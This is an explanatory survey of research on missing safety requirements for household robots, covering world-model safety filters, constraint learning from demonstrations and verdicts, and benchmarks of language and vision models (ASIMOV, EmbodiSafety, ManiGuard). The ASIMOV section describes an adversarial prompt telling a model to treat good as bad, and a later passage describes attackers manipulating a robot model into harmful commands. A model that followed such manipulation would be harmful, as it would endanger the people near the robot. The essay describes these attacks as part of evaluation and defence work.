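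But a simulator can produce only the events its programmers put into it. The lunar simulator treats loose soil as a soft surface, not as a mass of grains. If a simulated bedroom has a blanket and a heater but does not model combustion, the blanket will not burn even if it lies there every night for seven months.

### Learning from pictures of spills

Candy sliding out of a soft bag is hard to simulate. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) replaces the simulator with a *world model*, a neural network that learns from recordings how a scene changes when the robot acts. The network compresses camera images into a list of numbers, the *latent state*, and predicts the next list from the current one and an action. A second network, trained on images labeled by people, estimates from the latent state whether a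 failure is visible.

The researchers then calculated which latent states lead to failure whatever the robot does. They used the Hamilton-Jacobi recursion, with the robot practicing inside the world model instead of the real room. The latent state for their real robot consists of 98,304 numbers, too many for a grid, so another neural network learned the values. In operation, a safety filter uses these values to judge the predicted result of each proposed action.

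The first test of the method used a simulated car that had to avoid an obstacle, a problem small enough to solve exactly. Out of 250 starting states from which a crash was avoidable, the image-based controller avoided it in 240. A controller given the car's exact position and heading avoided it in 246.

In a second simulation, a robot arm had to lift a block from between two others without knocking them over. In one unsafe run, the value network classified the state as lost at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, while the failure detector reacted only at step 28, when they had fallen. Over 50 attempts, the filter reduced the share of runs with a fallen block from 36 to 20 percent, and the arm completed the task in all the others. With a method that instead limits the estimated risk, the share was 22 percent at the strict setting, but the arm left the task unfinished in 70 percent of runs.

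The researchers then tested a real robot arm that had to lift an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. They recorded 1,300 movements for training. In 1,000 the arm moved randomly, in 150 a person lifted the bag safely by remote control, and in another 150 the person spilled candy. They also deliberately trained a poor policy that lifted the bag by its closed end. On its own, this policy spilled candy in 11 of 15 runs. With the filter, it spilled candy in 4, and in 3 of those only one piece fell out. The filter did not interfere with a good policy.

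The experiment used real spills, so it needed no simulator, and nobody wrote a formula for a spill. But a person still had to decide that spilling was a failure, cause 150 spills, and label the images. Causing failures to collect data is reasonable with candy, but much harder to justify with hot oil, and impossible to justify with fires in occupied homes.

The filter worked with Skittles bags of other colors and with a black cloth on the table, but it failed to prevent spills with two kinds of M&M's, which come in stiffer, more papery bags. In one case it intervened before the candy fell out but could not stop the spill. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the image network recognized the similarity between the bags, while the part that predicts motion had learned only how a Skittles bag moves. They conclude that the filter can protect only against outcomes the world model can predict, so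 the model's training data must include some unsafe events.

Another limitation is that each new constraint requires a new calculation. *AnySafe* (2025) addresses this with a filter that accepts the constraint as a picture during operation. In its test with a real arm, the robot sweeps small objects across a table while avoiding the arrangement in the picture. This would help a household that discovers a new danger, but somebody still has to think of the danger first.

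### Treating the unfamiliar as dangerous

World models can also wrongly predict that a dangerous action is safe. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, describe a simulated car whose training data never showed it entering a certain forbidden area. The world model predicted that the car would jump from there to a safe place. A filter that relied on this prediction would let the car drive in.

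They address this by treating uncertainty as a failure. Several networks predict the next latent state, and if their predictions differ by more than a threshold, the filter avoids the action as it would avoid a known failure. The researchers set the threshold using recordings held out of training, so that the predictions rarely differ that much in familiar situations.

In one test, a car had to stay within a lane 1.2 meters wide, and the training data consisted of 1,000 safe drives, with no examples of the car leaving the lane. The method still recognized 95 percent of the unsafe states and 93 percent of the safe ones. With a somewhat looser threshold, it recognized only 43 percent of the unsafe ones.

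This experiment comes closest of them all to supplying a missing requirement, because the robot avoided a failure it had never been given a signal for. It worked because the unfamiliar area was also the dangerous one. The recorded drives had all stayed in the lane, so the rule was implicit in the data. In a home, many unfamiliar things are harmless, such as a new sofa, and some familiar things are dangerous. If the home robot's training data included blankets on heaters that happened to be off, the networks would make similar predictions about what happens when the robot lays a blanket on a heater.

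Caution in unfamiliar situations can also keep a robot from finishing its task. In a simulation, an arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three, starting from 1,000 different positions. Without a filter, it failed 41 percent of the time. A filter that covered only known failures reduced this to 30 percent, and the uncertainty-aware filter reduced it to 20 percent. But the uncertainty-aware filter overrode the policy 38 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for the simpler filter, and the share of unfinished attempts rose from 1 to 8 percent.

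Seo and colleagues also tested the method on a real robot arm that played Jenga, a game in which players pull blocks out of a tower without making it collapse. They trained the world model on 720 recordings, 90 of which showed failures. When they replayed 50 sequences of actions that had brought down the tower, the tower collapsed less often with the uncertainty-aware filter than with the simpler one. They caution that the method does not rule out failures, and that the world model can be wrong even about situations similar to its training data.

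### When the networks agree on a wrong answer

*When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) demonstrated that last problem with another simulated car. The researchers trained a world model on 1,500 drives, then added a slippery zone in which the car moved 1.5 times as fast as before. The prediction networks had all learned from the same data and made the same mistake, so their disagreement stayed low and earlier filters let the car crash into an obstacle.

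Cao and Bansal's filter instead measures the world model's recent errors by comparing, at each step, the predicted latent state with the one obtained from the camera. The larger these errors, the wider the range of possible next states the filter allows for, and it evaluates the proposed action by the worst of them. When the car entered the slippery zone, the errors grew and the filter steered it away in time. The method also reduced failures in hardware experiments. Its statistical guarantee limits how often the prediction error exceeds the expected range, but doesn't limit how often the robot has an accident.

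This correction works only if the camera shows a difference before it is too late. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (November 2026) points out that a safe and an unsafe state can have the same latent state, and the filter it describes must then treat them alike. A heater with its timer set for six o'clock may look exactly like an unplugged one. After the home robot lays the blanket on it, every image during the night matches the prediction of a blanket lying still. The first large prediction error comes when the blanket starts to smoke.

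## Experiments in which people supply the missing requirements

The home robot's camera cannot show that a heater will switch on at six, but the people who live in the house know it will. Although they may never think to write "no blankets on the heater", they would put the blanket somewhere else if they tidied the room themselves, and they might object if they saw the robot drape it there. Several research groups have built methods that turn such behavior and reactions into constraints.

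### What a detour reveals

*Inverse constraint learning* infers a constraint from what an expert chose not to do. The robot knows the reward and treats the expert's behavior as evidence of an unwritten limit, whereas inverse reward design treats the designer's written reward as evidence. If the expert passes up a quicker route, something probably ruled it out. *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, a 2019 conference paper by Chou, Ozay and Berenson, makes this precise by reasoning that if a demonstration is safe and as efficient as safety allows, then every more efficient route the robot could physically have taken contains at least one unsafe state.

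Suppose a person steers the home robot across a room of three rows and five columns, and each move deducts one point. The straight route from start to goal takes four moves, but the person drives along the top row, which takes six.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | path | path | path | path | path |
| Middle | start | ? | ? | ? | goal |
| Bottom | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? |

The straight route is the only one shorter than six moves, so at least one of the three cells between start and goal must be forbidden. The robot cannot determine which, so 2³ − 1 = 7 combinations remain. Each of the five cells in the bottom row may be allowed or forbidden, because no route through them is shorter than the one the person took. This gives another 2⁵ = 32 combinations, so 7 × 32 = 224 sets of forbidden cells explain the drive equally well. One of these sets forbids all eight cells the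 person did not enter.

Chou and colleagues' method labels a state safe if every explanation that fits the data allows it, unsafe if every one forbids it, and unsure otherwise. After this drive, the seven cells on the person's path are safe and the other eight are unsure. More demonstrations would help, but Chou and colleagues concede that demonstrations may never come up against every part of a constraint.

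### Several tasks instead of one

Learning algorithms tend toward the explanation that forbids too much. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, describe why, and use several tasks to prevent it. Their method works like a game between a constraint and a set of policies:

1. The algorithm starts with a guess at the constraint.
2. For each task, it trains a policy to earn as much reward as it can under that guess.
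3. It compares what these policies do with what the experts did, and picks a new constraint that penalizes the policies as much as possible and the experts not at all.
4. It returns to step 2 with the new constraint.

Standard training makes policies somewhat random, so with a single task they enter every cell they can reach. The constraint that best separates them from the expert then forbids every cell the expert did not visit. Experts doing other tasks visit some of those cells, which rules out this constraint.

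In the small room, three ordinary drives can locate the constraint that the detour revealed. Suppose the real problem is a loose floorboard in the center cell. On a second errand, the person drives straight along the bottom row, which clears all five of its cells and reduces the 224 explanations to seven. A third drive from top to bottom through column 2 leaves three, and a fourth through column 4 leaves only the correct one.

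Real constraints need far more demonstrations. Kim and colleagues prove that the data determine an arbitrary constraint, up to its scale, if there are as many distinct expert policies as combinations of state and action. Each expert must also lose some reward because of the constraint, and none may be a mixture of the others. The small room would need 60 experts, since it has 15 cells with four possible moves in each. Four drives were enough above only because each cell was simply allowed or forbidden, while the theorem covers constraints that assign a separate penalty to every move in every cell.

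A second, weaker condition is more practical. If the demonstrated tasks are a random sample of the tasks the robot will face, enough of them guarantee that the robot will be nearly as safe as the experts on average, though it may still do badly on a rare task. The number of demonstrated tasks the proof requires for a given accuracy grows with the square of a task's length, so tasks ten times as long require a hundred times as many demonstrated tasks.

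Kim and colleagues tested the method on a simulated four-legged robot in a maze whose walls it could walk through for a penalty. The algorithm recovered roughly the whole wall layout when it learned from ten tasks. With only one task, it inferred walls that did not exist and would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. Learning ten constraints separately and then combining them also failed.

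### Forbidding the point of no return

Even an ideal algorithm may not recover the rule the expert had in mind. In the hallway example, the home robot needed 2.05 meters, including its margin, to stop from 2 meters per second, so a careful driver never gets closer to a wall at that speed. The recordings therefore look the same whether the rule is "do not touch the wall" or "do not get closer than 2.05 meters to the wall at 2 meters per second".

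In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) prove that under ideal conditions the algorithm learns the second kind of rule, which forbids every state from which failure is inevitable, meaning everything outside the largest feasible set. They checked this with two simulated cars, one agile and one sluggish, avoiding the same round obstacle. From about 200 demonstrations for each car, the algorithm learned a larger forbidden area for the sluggish one, and both areas resembled those from a Hamilton-Jacobi calculation.

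A constraint of this kind does not transfer well to other machines. A new robot with brakes twice as strong could stop from 2 meters per second in one meter, so it would need only 1.05 meters with the margin. Under the old constraint, it would still start braking at 2.05 meters, which is earlier than necessary.

The same property is an advantage when harm is delayed. Someone who knows about the timer never lays a blanket on the heater, so no recording contains that state, and the algorithm can learn to forbid it without seeing the fire that could start several hours later. This works only if the heater was the more convenient place. If the bed was closer, the person gave up nothing by using it, and the robot learns nothing about heaters. The robot's state must also distinguish a heater from a low cabinet.

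### Learning from safe recordings alone

In step 2 of Kim and colleagues' method, the policies learn through practice, and they would break rules if they practiced in a real room. Other methods learn from a fixed set of recordings, but some of these recordings include drivers who may have broken the constraint. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) uses only safe recordings of experts.

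The algorithm first learns from the recordings how the robot responds to commands. It then takes a short stretch of a demonstration, changes the commands slightly at random, and predicts the result. If the changed version would have earned more reward than the original, including an estimate of future reward, the algorithm treats the changed version as a violation. The paper proves that this inference is valid if the expert behaves optimally and the predictions are exact.

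In four simulated mazes, Zhang and colleagues compared the learned forbidden region with the true one by dividing the area they shared by the total area they covered, so a perfect match would score 1. Their method averaged 0.707, compared with 0.425 for the main earlier method, which also received the riskier recordings. Robots that planned with the learned maps spent 4 to 9 percent of their time in forbidden areas, compared with 14 to 21 percent with the earlier method. Even a planner with the true map spent up to 6 percent of its time there, because the robot cut corners.

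All these methods depend on an expert who takes the best permitted route. In a simpler test, Zhang and colleagues estimated the position of a single wall from one demonstration. Their estimate was −2.98 for one simulated robot, where the true value was −3.0, and −2.05 for another, whose demonstration fitted the assumption of optimal behavior less well. Kim and colleagues found that random noise in the expert's actions did little harm, as the robot still learned to be as safe as the expert and earned more reward. A habit is worse than noise because it doesn't average out. A person who regularly walks around the table to look out of the window would teach the robot that the direct way is forbidden.

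The data rarely determine the constraint, so designers also have to choose how cautious the robot should be where it is unsure. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) builds this choice into the learning algorithm, which rates each action by a mixture of expected reward and estimated safety to balance excessive caution against the risk of unsafe steps.

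### One verdict for a whole run

Someone who can't demonstrate a task may still be able to watch a run and judge whether it was safe. Many earlier methods require a judgment on every state and action, so the person has to identify when the robot went wrong. A method called RLSF accepts one verdict per run, but designers must specify how many constraints there are and how much violation each allows, neither of which they know for a missing requirement.

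Low and Kumar (2025), in *TRACES*, need only the verdicts. Their method, TraCeS, has to solve a problem of *credit assignment*, which means working out which steps made a run unsafe. A neural network reads the run step by step and estimates the probability that everything up to that point is safe. Each step gets a score, f, equal to the new probability divided by the previous one. The scores multiply to give the probability for the whole run:

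P(the run is safe) = f₀ × f₁ × f₂ × …

Suppose the home robot picks up a pan, drives to the table, tilts the pan and parks, and the network's estimates after these four steps are 0.99, 0.98, 0.20 and 0.20. The steps' scores are 0.99, 0.99, 0.20 and 1.00, so the method blames the tilt. The network could not learn this from one run. It also needs runs that people judged safe, in which the robot picked up the pan, drove and parked without tilting it.

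TraCeS then trains a policy to earn reward while keeping the estimated share of safe runs at 90 percent or more. Low and Kumar chose this figure because demanding 100 percent would make the policy very conservative. Allowing one unsafe run in ten may be acceptable when the risk is scuffed furniture, but not when the risk is a hot oil spill.

The experiments tested TraCeS on 12 simulated tasks with a hidden rule that a run is unsafe if more than 25 of its steps are in violation. On average, TraCeS stayed within this limit in every task. In the eight tasks of the paper's main comparison, it earned more reward than RLSF in six and needed fewer verdicts in six. RLSF was often safer, averaging 1.6 steps in violation against 16.2 for TraCeS in one task, but in another it exceeded the limit with an average of 33.8.

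In that comparison, TraCeS used about 2,700 to 5,800 verdicts per task during training, not counting those for an initial training phase. A script supplied all of them. A person who spent a minute judging each run would need 46 to 97 hours per task to supply that many.

### When the harm comes hours later

Credit assignment becomes much harder when the harm is delayed. In Low and Kumar's experiments, the blame was heaviest in the few steps just after a run passed the limit of 25, and lighter on the earlier violations. A robot can learn from blame that arrives a few steps late. Suppose, though, that people judge recordings of the home robot's evenings. They call a recording that ends at midnight safe because it shows a tidy room. Only recordings that continue past six in the morning show a fire. The network will correctly learn that the night became unsafe when the blanket began to smoke,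 but by then the robot has been parked for hours.

If people judge only complete nights, the network can blame any step between the release of the blanket and the smoke, because the product of the scores is the same whichever step it blames. There are 288,000 such steps from ten in the evening until six in the morning, at ten steps a second. To single out the release, the network would have to compare nights with the blanket on the heater, nights with it on the bed, and nights with the timer off, so it would need examples of several fires.

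TraCeS adds to the difficulty by discounting the logarithms of the scores, which keeps its sums finite but gives late steps almost no weight. With a discount factor of 0.99, a score of 0.01 at step 1,000 contributes about −0.0002 to a sum that can fall to −0.105 before the constraint is broken.

The method also assumes that the probability of safety can only fall during a run. Low and Kumar argue that later actions cannot undo an unsafe one. This is true of a burn, but a person can undo the danger of a blanket left on the heater by lifting it off at five. The network cannot lower its estimate when the robot releases the blanket and raise it again when a person steps in, so each night that someone removes the blanket counts as evidence that releasing it was harmless.

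### Objections in plain words

A person who knows the cause of a danger can name it. *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback* (Santos, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that lets people add constraints while a robot is driving. When someone says "Avoid the area surrounded by caution tape", a vision-language model, which links words to images, draws a box around the area in the camera picture. The robot uses a depth sensor to project the box onto the floor and adds this patch to its set of failures. It then updates its Hamilton-Jacobi calculation, starting from the previous solution to save time, and a safety filter enforces the result.

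In two simulated homes and on a real wheeled robot, only this combination avoided both the physical obstacles and the areas people had named. A planner given the same words but no filter either collided or drove through the forbidden area. On the real robot, obeying the caution tape lengthened the trip from about 18 to 26 seconds.

Suppose someone tells the home robot "do not drive through my work area". Let d_work be the distance to the edge of that area. With the usual margin of five centimeters, the new constraint is 0.05 − d_work ≤ 0, and the robot must also keep to

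d_work ≥ 0.05 + v²/(2b).

A robot 40 centimeters from the edge and driving toward it at 1 meter per second was in a feasible state until the person spoke. Now it needs 55 centimeters, so it cannot avoid a violation. The update also takes time, about three seconds in one of Santos and colleagues' simulations. If the robot keeps its speed during those three seconds and can then slow by 1 meter per second each second, it needs the following distances.

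| Speed (m/s) | Distance needed once the rule is in force (m) | Distance needed when the person speaks (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 1.68 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 3.55 |
| 2 | 2.05 | 8.05 |

Few rooms are eight meters long. The robot would do better to brake as soon as it hears an objection and do the calculation afterward.

The wording of a requirement also affects how much space the robot avoids. For an exercise corner in one of the simulated homes, "floormat and weights" produced a forbidden area 0.83 times the true size, while "exercise station" produced one 4.04 times the true size. In a 20-square-meter room with a 3-square-meter work area, the same ratios would close off 2.5 or 12.1 square meters. "My work area" is as vague as "exercise station", and the robot would also have to determine whose work area it is and whether it may drive in to deliver coffee.

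Some spoken rules refer to past events. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints*, collected 3,365 constraints from online workers and trained simulated agents to obey them. One type forbids entering a place only after a particular event, as in "Make sure you don't walk on water after walking on grass." A rule about blankets and timers would have this form. But the researchers told the workers which hazard to describe, so the workers had to word the constraint but not discover the hazard.

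### Rules about the order of events

Demonstrations can also teach a robot the order in which things should happen. In *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints*, Watanabe, Renninger and colleagues (2025) record each demonstration as a list of events and turn the lists into an *automaton*, a diagram of stages connected by events. The algorithm starts with a tree that contains every demonstration separately, then merges similar stages. The more stages it merges, the more the automaton generalizes beyond the demonstrations.

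In one simulated task, a robot has to reach a charging station without entering lava. If it gets wet, it must dry off on a carpet before charging. From five demonstrations, the algorithm learned that the robot must charge and that, if wet, it must dry off first. It also learned that the robot must go to the charger in the next step after leaving the carpet, because the robot did so in every demonstration that included the carpet. With a setting that merged more stages, the automaton required only that the robot reach the charger and included no requirements about lava or water. How to choose this setting is an open problem.

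Watanabe and colleagues prevent such results with a safety rule in linear temporal logic, which can express "never" and "in the next step". The designer has to supply this rule, while the algorithm learns the task from demonstrations. The rule forbids lava, and it forbids charging after contact with water until the robot has crossed the carpet or spent ten steps in a row on empty floor. The algorithm merges two stages only if they have the same status under the rule, so the final automaton cannot permit a violation.

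The automaton has two advantages over the constraints that Qadri and colleagues studied. It refers to events, such as getting wet, rather than positions and speeds, so the same automaton worked in new layouts and for a robot that could move only diagonally. People can also read it and notice, for instance, that lava is missing, though they may not do so reliably, since participants in Siu and colleagues' study often approved faulty rules.

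### Whether people notice the danger

All of these methods except the written safety rule rely on people to recognize hazards. Most of the experiments did not test whether people can do this. Kim and colleagues' experts were policies trained with the true constraint, and Low and Kumar's script had access to the true limit. Santos and colleagues tested a fixed set of commands. The results measure how well robots learn from correct answers, but people will sometimes give wrong ones.

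There is some reason to expect people to notice hazards that are in plain view. In the study by Rani and colleagues, untrained people were good at recognizing which video matched a specification. Most adults who saw a short clip of a blanket on a heater would probably object, even if the clip ended long before the fire, because they know that a heater can set a blanket on fire. They would be less likely to object to a bowl of peanuts on a table if they did not know about a guest's allergy, or to a clear liquid poured into a bucket that already contains bleach. A longer clip would help with the bucket, because the fumes come soon, but it would help with the peanuts only if it lasted until the guest had eaten.

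Demonstrators who know about a danger may still conceal it by accident. For example, a careful owner might always unplug the heater before recording, then lay the blanket on it to fold it. The recordings would show blankets on heaters and no harm, but not the unplugging. Inverse constraint learning treats whatever an expert does as allowed, so the robot would conclude that heaters are an acceptable place for blankets.

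People also disagree, and each method settles disagreements differently, whether or not its designers intended it to. Kim and colleagues' multi-task algorithm considers only constraints that no expert breaks. If one member of a household avoids the antique rug and another drives the robot over it, driving on the rug counts as allowed. With TraCeS, the estimate from a network trained on conflicting verdicts will tend toward the share of people who called a run safe. If 19 out of 20 did, the estimate is 0.95 and the run meets the 90 percent requirement, even if the twentieth person has an allergy that makes the run unsafe for them. In Santos and colleagues' method, every objection adds to the forbidden area and no command removes anything from it, so the strictest person prevails. A household might reasonably prefer any of these outcomes for a rug, but only the last is acceptable for an allergy.

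A robot can reduce the burden on people by choosing what to ask them. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Qiu, Chiu and Chou, 2025) describes an algorithm that estimates the unknown constraint and how uncertain that estimate is in each place, then requests a demonstration with a particular start and goal. In simulation and on hardware, it learned constraints more accurately than a method that chose the start and goal at random. In the small room, a robot using this algorithm might ask for a demonstration of a drive from top to bottom through column 2. TraCeS uses the uncertainty of its scores to select runs for people to judge, and it did about as well this way as when the script judged every run.

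With both algorithms, the robot asks about cases where its estimates are uncertain. If the home robot's state describes the heater only as a flat surface at knee height, and a hundred recordings show blankets on such surfaces, the robot will not be uncertain and will not ask about the heater.

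## Tests of language and vision models as a source of requirements

The home robot's designers never wrote that a blanket on a heater can catch fire, but language models learn from safety leaflets, news reports and product manuals that mention it. Designers could use a model to write the rules they forgot before the robot ships. Alternatively, a model that also takes in images could judge each action while the robot works, including actions that no rule covers. Researchers have tested both uses.

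### Writing rules from photographs

A *robot constitution* is a list of rules in ordinary language that designers place at the start of a model's prompt. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, generate such rules from photographs:

1. They take an ordinary picture of a home or office from a camera on a robot or on a person's head.
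2. A vision-language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, proposes a change that would make the scene dangerous, such as adding a small child or a chainsaw. An image generator then makes the change.
3. The model describes several situations that fit the new picture and writes instructions that would lead to good, neutral or bad results in each.
4. It also writes rules against the bad results, such as "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being".

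Many of the rules overlap, and some conflict. The most successful way of combining them uses a language model to go through the whole list and add a rule to the constitution only if no earlier rule covers it and it creates no ethical conflict.

A model can also amend the rules by generating a situation in which a rule gives the wrong result, adding an exception, and repeating this until it finds no further problem. Suppose a rule says "never put cloth on a heater". The model might generate a case in which someone covers a heater for the summer, and add "unless the heater is off". The amended rule is more sensible, but it would let the home robot lay the blanket on a heater whose timer starts at six. Another round might add timers, if the model generates a case that involves one. This is McCarthy's qualification problem again, although a model can work through exceptions much faster than a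 person can. In one case, ten rounds of amendment turned 128 rules totaling 12,520 characters into a text of about 298,000 characters.

### Agreement with people

Sermanet and colleagues built the ASIMOV benchmark to test the constitutions. Each question describes a situation, sometimes with a picture, and an instruction. People vote on whether the instruction is undesirable. A model without a constitution answers the same question, and a model with one decides whether the instruction violates it. The score, called *alignment*, is the percentage of answers that match the people's. Some questions come from the altered photographs and some are ethical dilemmas. Others, such as one in which someone slices carrots without the slicer's guard, come from injury reports by about 100 American hospitals.

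| Rules given to Gemini 1.5 Pro | Normal prompt | Adversarial prompt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6 | 33.6 | 58.6 |
| Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics | 85.1 | 65.1 | 75.1 |
| 128 generated rules | 85.6 | 63.4 | 74.5 |
| The same rules after ten rounds of amendment | 87.7 | 80.9 | 84.3 |

The adversarial prompt told the model to treat good as bad and bad as good, but still to obey its constitution. The paper's top result, 84.3 percent, is an average over both prompts, so most of the improvement over 58.6 percent comes from resistance to this manipulation. With a normal prompt, the long constitution added only about four points, and the model scored 86.3 percent with just the three words "Do no harm". The model evidently had most of the common sense already. Even the four-point gain is uncertain because, as Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge, the question was more ambiguous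 for the model without rules.

The gain was slightly larger on the injury questions, where six generated rules raised agreement from 89.7 to 94.7 percent. Those rules came only from photographs, which means they were useful for accidents that weren't used to write them.

Sermanet and colleagues also give reasons for using written rules apart from the test scores. People can read and edit the rules, and a hospital can choose different rules from a factory. A large model can also write rules containing knowledge that a small, fast model on board a robot may lack.

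### Naming a danger and foreseeing it

Recognizing a danger, such as poisoning when a child has a pill in its mouth, is easier than predicting how a particular action will affect it. ASIMOV-2.0, a later version of the benchmark, tests the two abilities separately. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) gave models written scenarios based on hospital reports and asked which of four injuries was most likely. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 were right 92.3 percent of the time on average. The best score was 74 percent when models judged whether an action would remove, reduce, increase or not affect the risk, and 66 percent when they judged how severe any remaining injury might be.

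Models also recognized risks less well in videos than in text, by 27 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40 for GPT-5. In another test, the models had to name the last moment at which a robot could still have prevented the injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by less than 0.75 seconds on average and came within half a second in 56 percent of the videos. Such accuracy is useful for catching a falling child, but the videos last only five to ten seconds, so the test can't measure whether a model would foresee a fire that starts eight hours later.

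Newer models still often fail at the whole task. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 1,092 tasks with a single image and 540 with a sequence of two to eight images. The model must choose to proceed, proceed with precautions, ask a question or refuse. In the sequences, it can also choose to fix a failure itself or hand over to a person. An answer counts as complete only if the choice is right, the explanation identifies the risk and the proposed next step would work. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, giving complete answers on 56.1 percent of the single-image tasks and 61.5 percent of the sequences.

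On single images, Claude Opus 5.5 chose the right response in 72.6 percent of tasks. It got both the response and the risk right in 69.6 percent, and the response, risk and next step all right in 56.1 percent. It therefore had more trouble deciding how to respond and exactly what to do than naming the danger. GPT-6 Astra had similar trouble with sequences that called for precautions. Even when it identified both the response and the risk correctly, its proposed handling was inadequate in 27.1 percent of cases.

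The sequences also show whether a model uses earlier events. GPT-5.6 Sol gave complete answers in 57.4 percent of these tasks, but only 43.1 percent when it saw just the latest image and 44.4 percent when the earlier images were in random order. Four weaker models lost at most about three points without the earlier images and hardly changed when the order was random. A robot that has loosened a jar lid would need the stronger model's ability to use earlier events so that it does not later lift the jar by the top. The single images contributed less than one might expect, since GPT-5.6 Sol still completed 32.3 percent of those tasks from the instruction alone.

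Google's most recent test, ASIMOV-Agentic, evaluates models that direct a robot by calling other programs. According to humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*, it measures whether a model refuses unsafe calls, predicts whether a task is possible and asks for human help when unsure. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports significant gains in following safety instructions and on a test of human proximity.

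### Obeying a rule in the prompt

Models can break a rule even when they have been told it. In another part of ASIMOV-2.0, Jindal and colleagues gave models a robot's limits, such as being unable to lift more than 20 kilograms, and asked them to point to suitable objects in a picture. The answers violated the stated limit in 38.6 to 75 percent of cases, depending on the model. Extra training on examples with written reasoning improved the results.

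Pointing requires no motor skill. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ManiGuard*, tested *vision-language-action models*, which turn camera images and an instruction directly into motor commands. In one of the simulated household tasks, a robot arm has to close a hinged jar that holds a can of beans and carry it to a marked place. The researchers trained three models on demonstrations that obeyed every safety rule. They trained a separate copy of each model with each of three forms of the instruction:

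- **No safety clause:** the instruction describes only the task.
- **Plain language:** it adds that the jar must stay on the table until it is closed, must not fall to the floor and must remain upright.
- **Temporal logic:** it adds the same rules as (jar_on_support) U (jar_closed) & G (!jar_dropped) & G (jar_upright), where U means "until", G means "always" and ! means "not".

They then tested each copy with its own form of instruction, while a program checked for rule violations at every step. The table shows the percentage of runs with a violation among runs in which the arm touched a relevant object.

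| Task | Model | No clause | Plain language | Temporal logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jar | π0.5 | 39.0 | 26.5 | 30.8 |
| Jar | GR00T N1.6 | 48.7 | 36.0 | 43.4 |
| Jar | SmolVLA | 69.7 | 58.4 | 66.7 |
| Stack | π0.5 | 30.3 | 38.5 | 37.3 |
| Stack | GR00T N1.6 | 61.8 | 68.7 | 59.5 |
| Stack | SmolVLA | 77.8 | 75.4 | 80.8 |

With the jar, the plain-language clause reduced violations by 11 to 13 points in all three models, and temporal logic reduced them by 3 to 8. On the stacking tasks, which take longer and involve several objects, the models committed more violations with a clause than without in four of the six comparisons. Each figure comes from only 59 to 83 runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. The improvement with the jar is more credible because it appears in every model.

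Even in the best result for the jar, the arm broke a rule in its own instruction in about one run out of four. The clause also didn't help π0.5 complete more of the jar tasks safely. It did so in 21 of 78 runs without a clause, 19 with a clause in plain language and 11 with one in temporal logic. Peng and colleagues suggest that a stated rule helps a model only with what it can already do, though they note that the jar and stacking tasks differ in more than length.

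The timing of the violations supports this explanation. Peng and colleagues measured it over the period from the arm's first contact with a relevant object to the time limit, for models whose instructions had no safety clause. SmolVLA usually broke a rule almost as soon as it touched something, with half of its violations in the first 5 percent of that period or earlier. In the stacking tasks, π0.5, the better model, got through the approach and failed later, with half of its violations after the first 25 percent.

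Checking only the final result would have missed many of these violations. Across all six kinds of task, 6 to 21 percent of the trained models' successful runs included a violation. Inaction can also be mistaken for safety. Before training on the demonstrations, the models seemed safe in 78 to 83 percent of runs, but in at least half of those the arm never touched a relevant object. Simulation also predicted a real arm's violation rate poorly. In twelve matched comparisons, simulated and real success rates were strongly correlated (0.91), but violation rates were practically uncorrelated (0.09).

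Designers can have a separate model check commands before they reach the motors. Sermanet and colleagues tried this in seven driving situations in which an attacker had already manipulated the main model into giving a harmful command, such as driving into a pedestrian. The second model judged every case correctly with some of the generated constitutions, and also without a constitution when the prompt included an instruction to reason explicitly and a warning that the situation was real. Such a check could stop the home robot from laying a blanket on a heater, provided the second model recognizes the heater. The robot still needs a constraint on its motion and a controller that can enforce it, because the check would not stop a spill caused by how the arm carries out an acceptable command.

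### Language models as hazard analysts

Engineers can also use a language model to help with a hazard analysis before deployment. In *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, Diemert and Weber (2023) tried this with ChatGPT on three versions of a water heater. Using the STPA method, they asked 78 questions, such as whether turning on the heating element too early could make the outgoing water hotter than 90 degrees Celsius. They found something correct and useful in 64 percent of the answers. As they made the system more complex, the share of incorrect words rose from 11 to 36 percent.

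In this experiment, Diemert and Weber told ChatGPT which events were dangerous and that there were no others, so it did not have to discover any hazards. In preliminary trials, when they didn't say that the list was complete, ChatGPT brought up further dangers, such as the water freezing. The restriction made the answers easier to compare, but it left untested the ability to discover hazards, which would help to find missing requirements.

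Later systems give the model more context and have it do more of the analysis. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, engineers define the losses and hazards and draw a diagram of the system. GPT-4o then drafts unsafe commands or accident scenarios, 50 at a time in the paper's experiments, and an engineer discards the wrong ones. This is meant to save time, since even a system with five components and 20 commands can lead to 80 unsafe commands and 320 scenarios.

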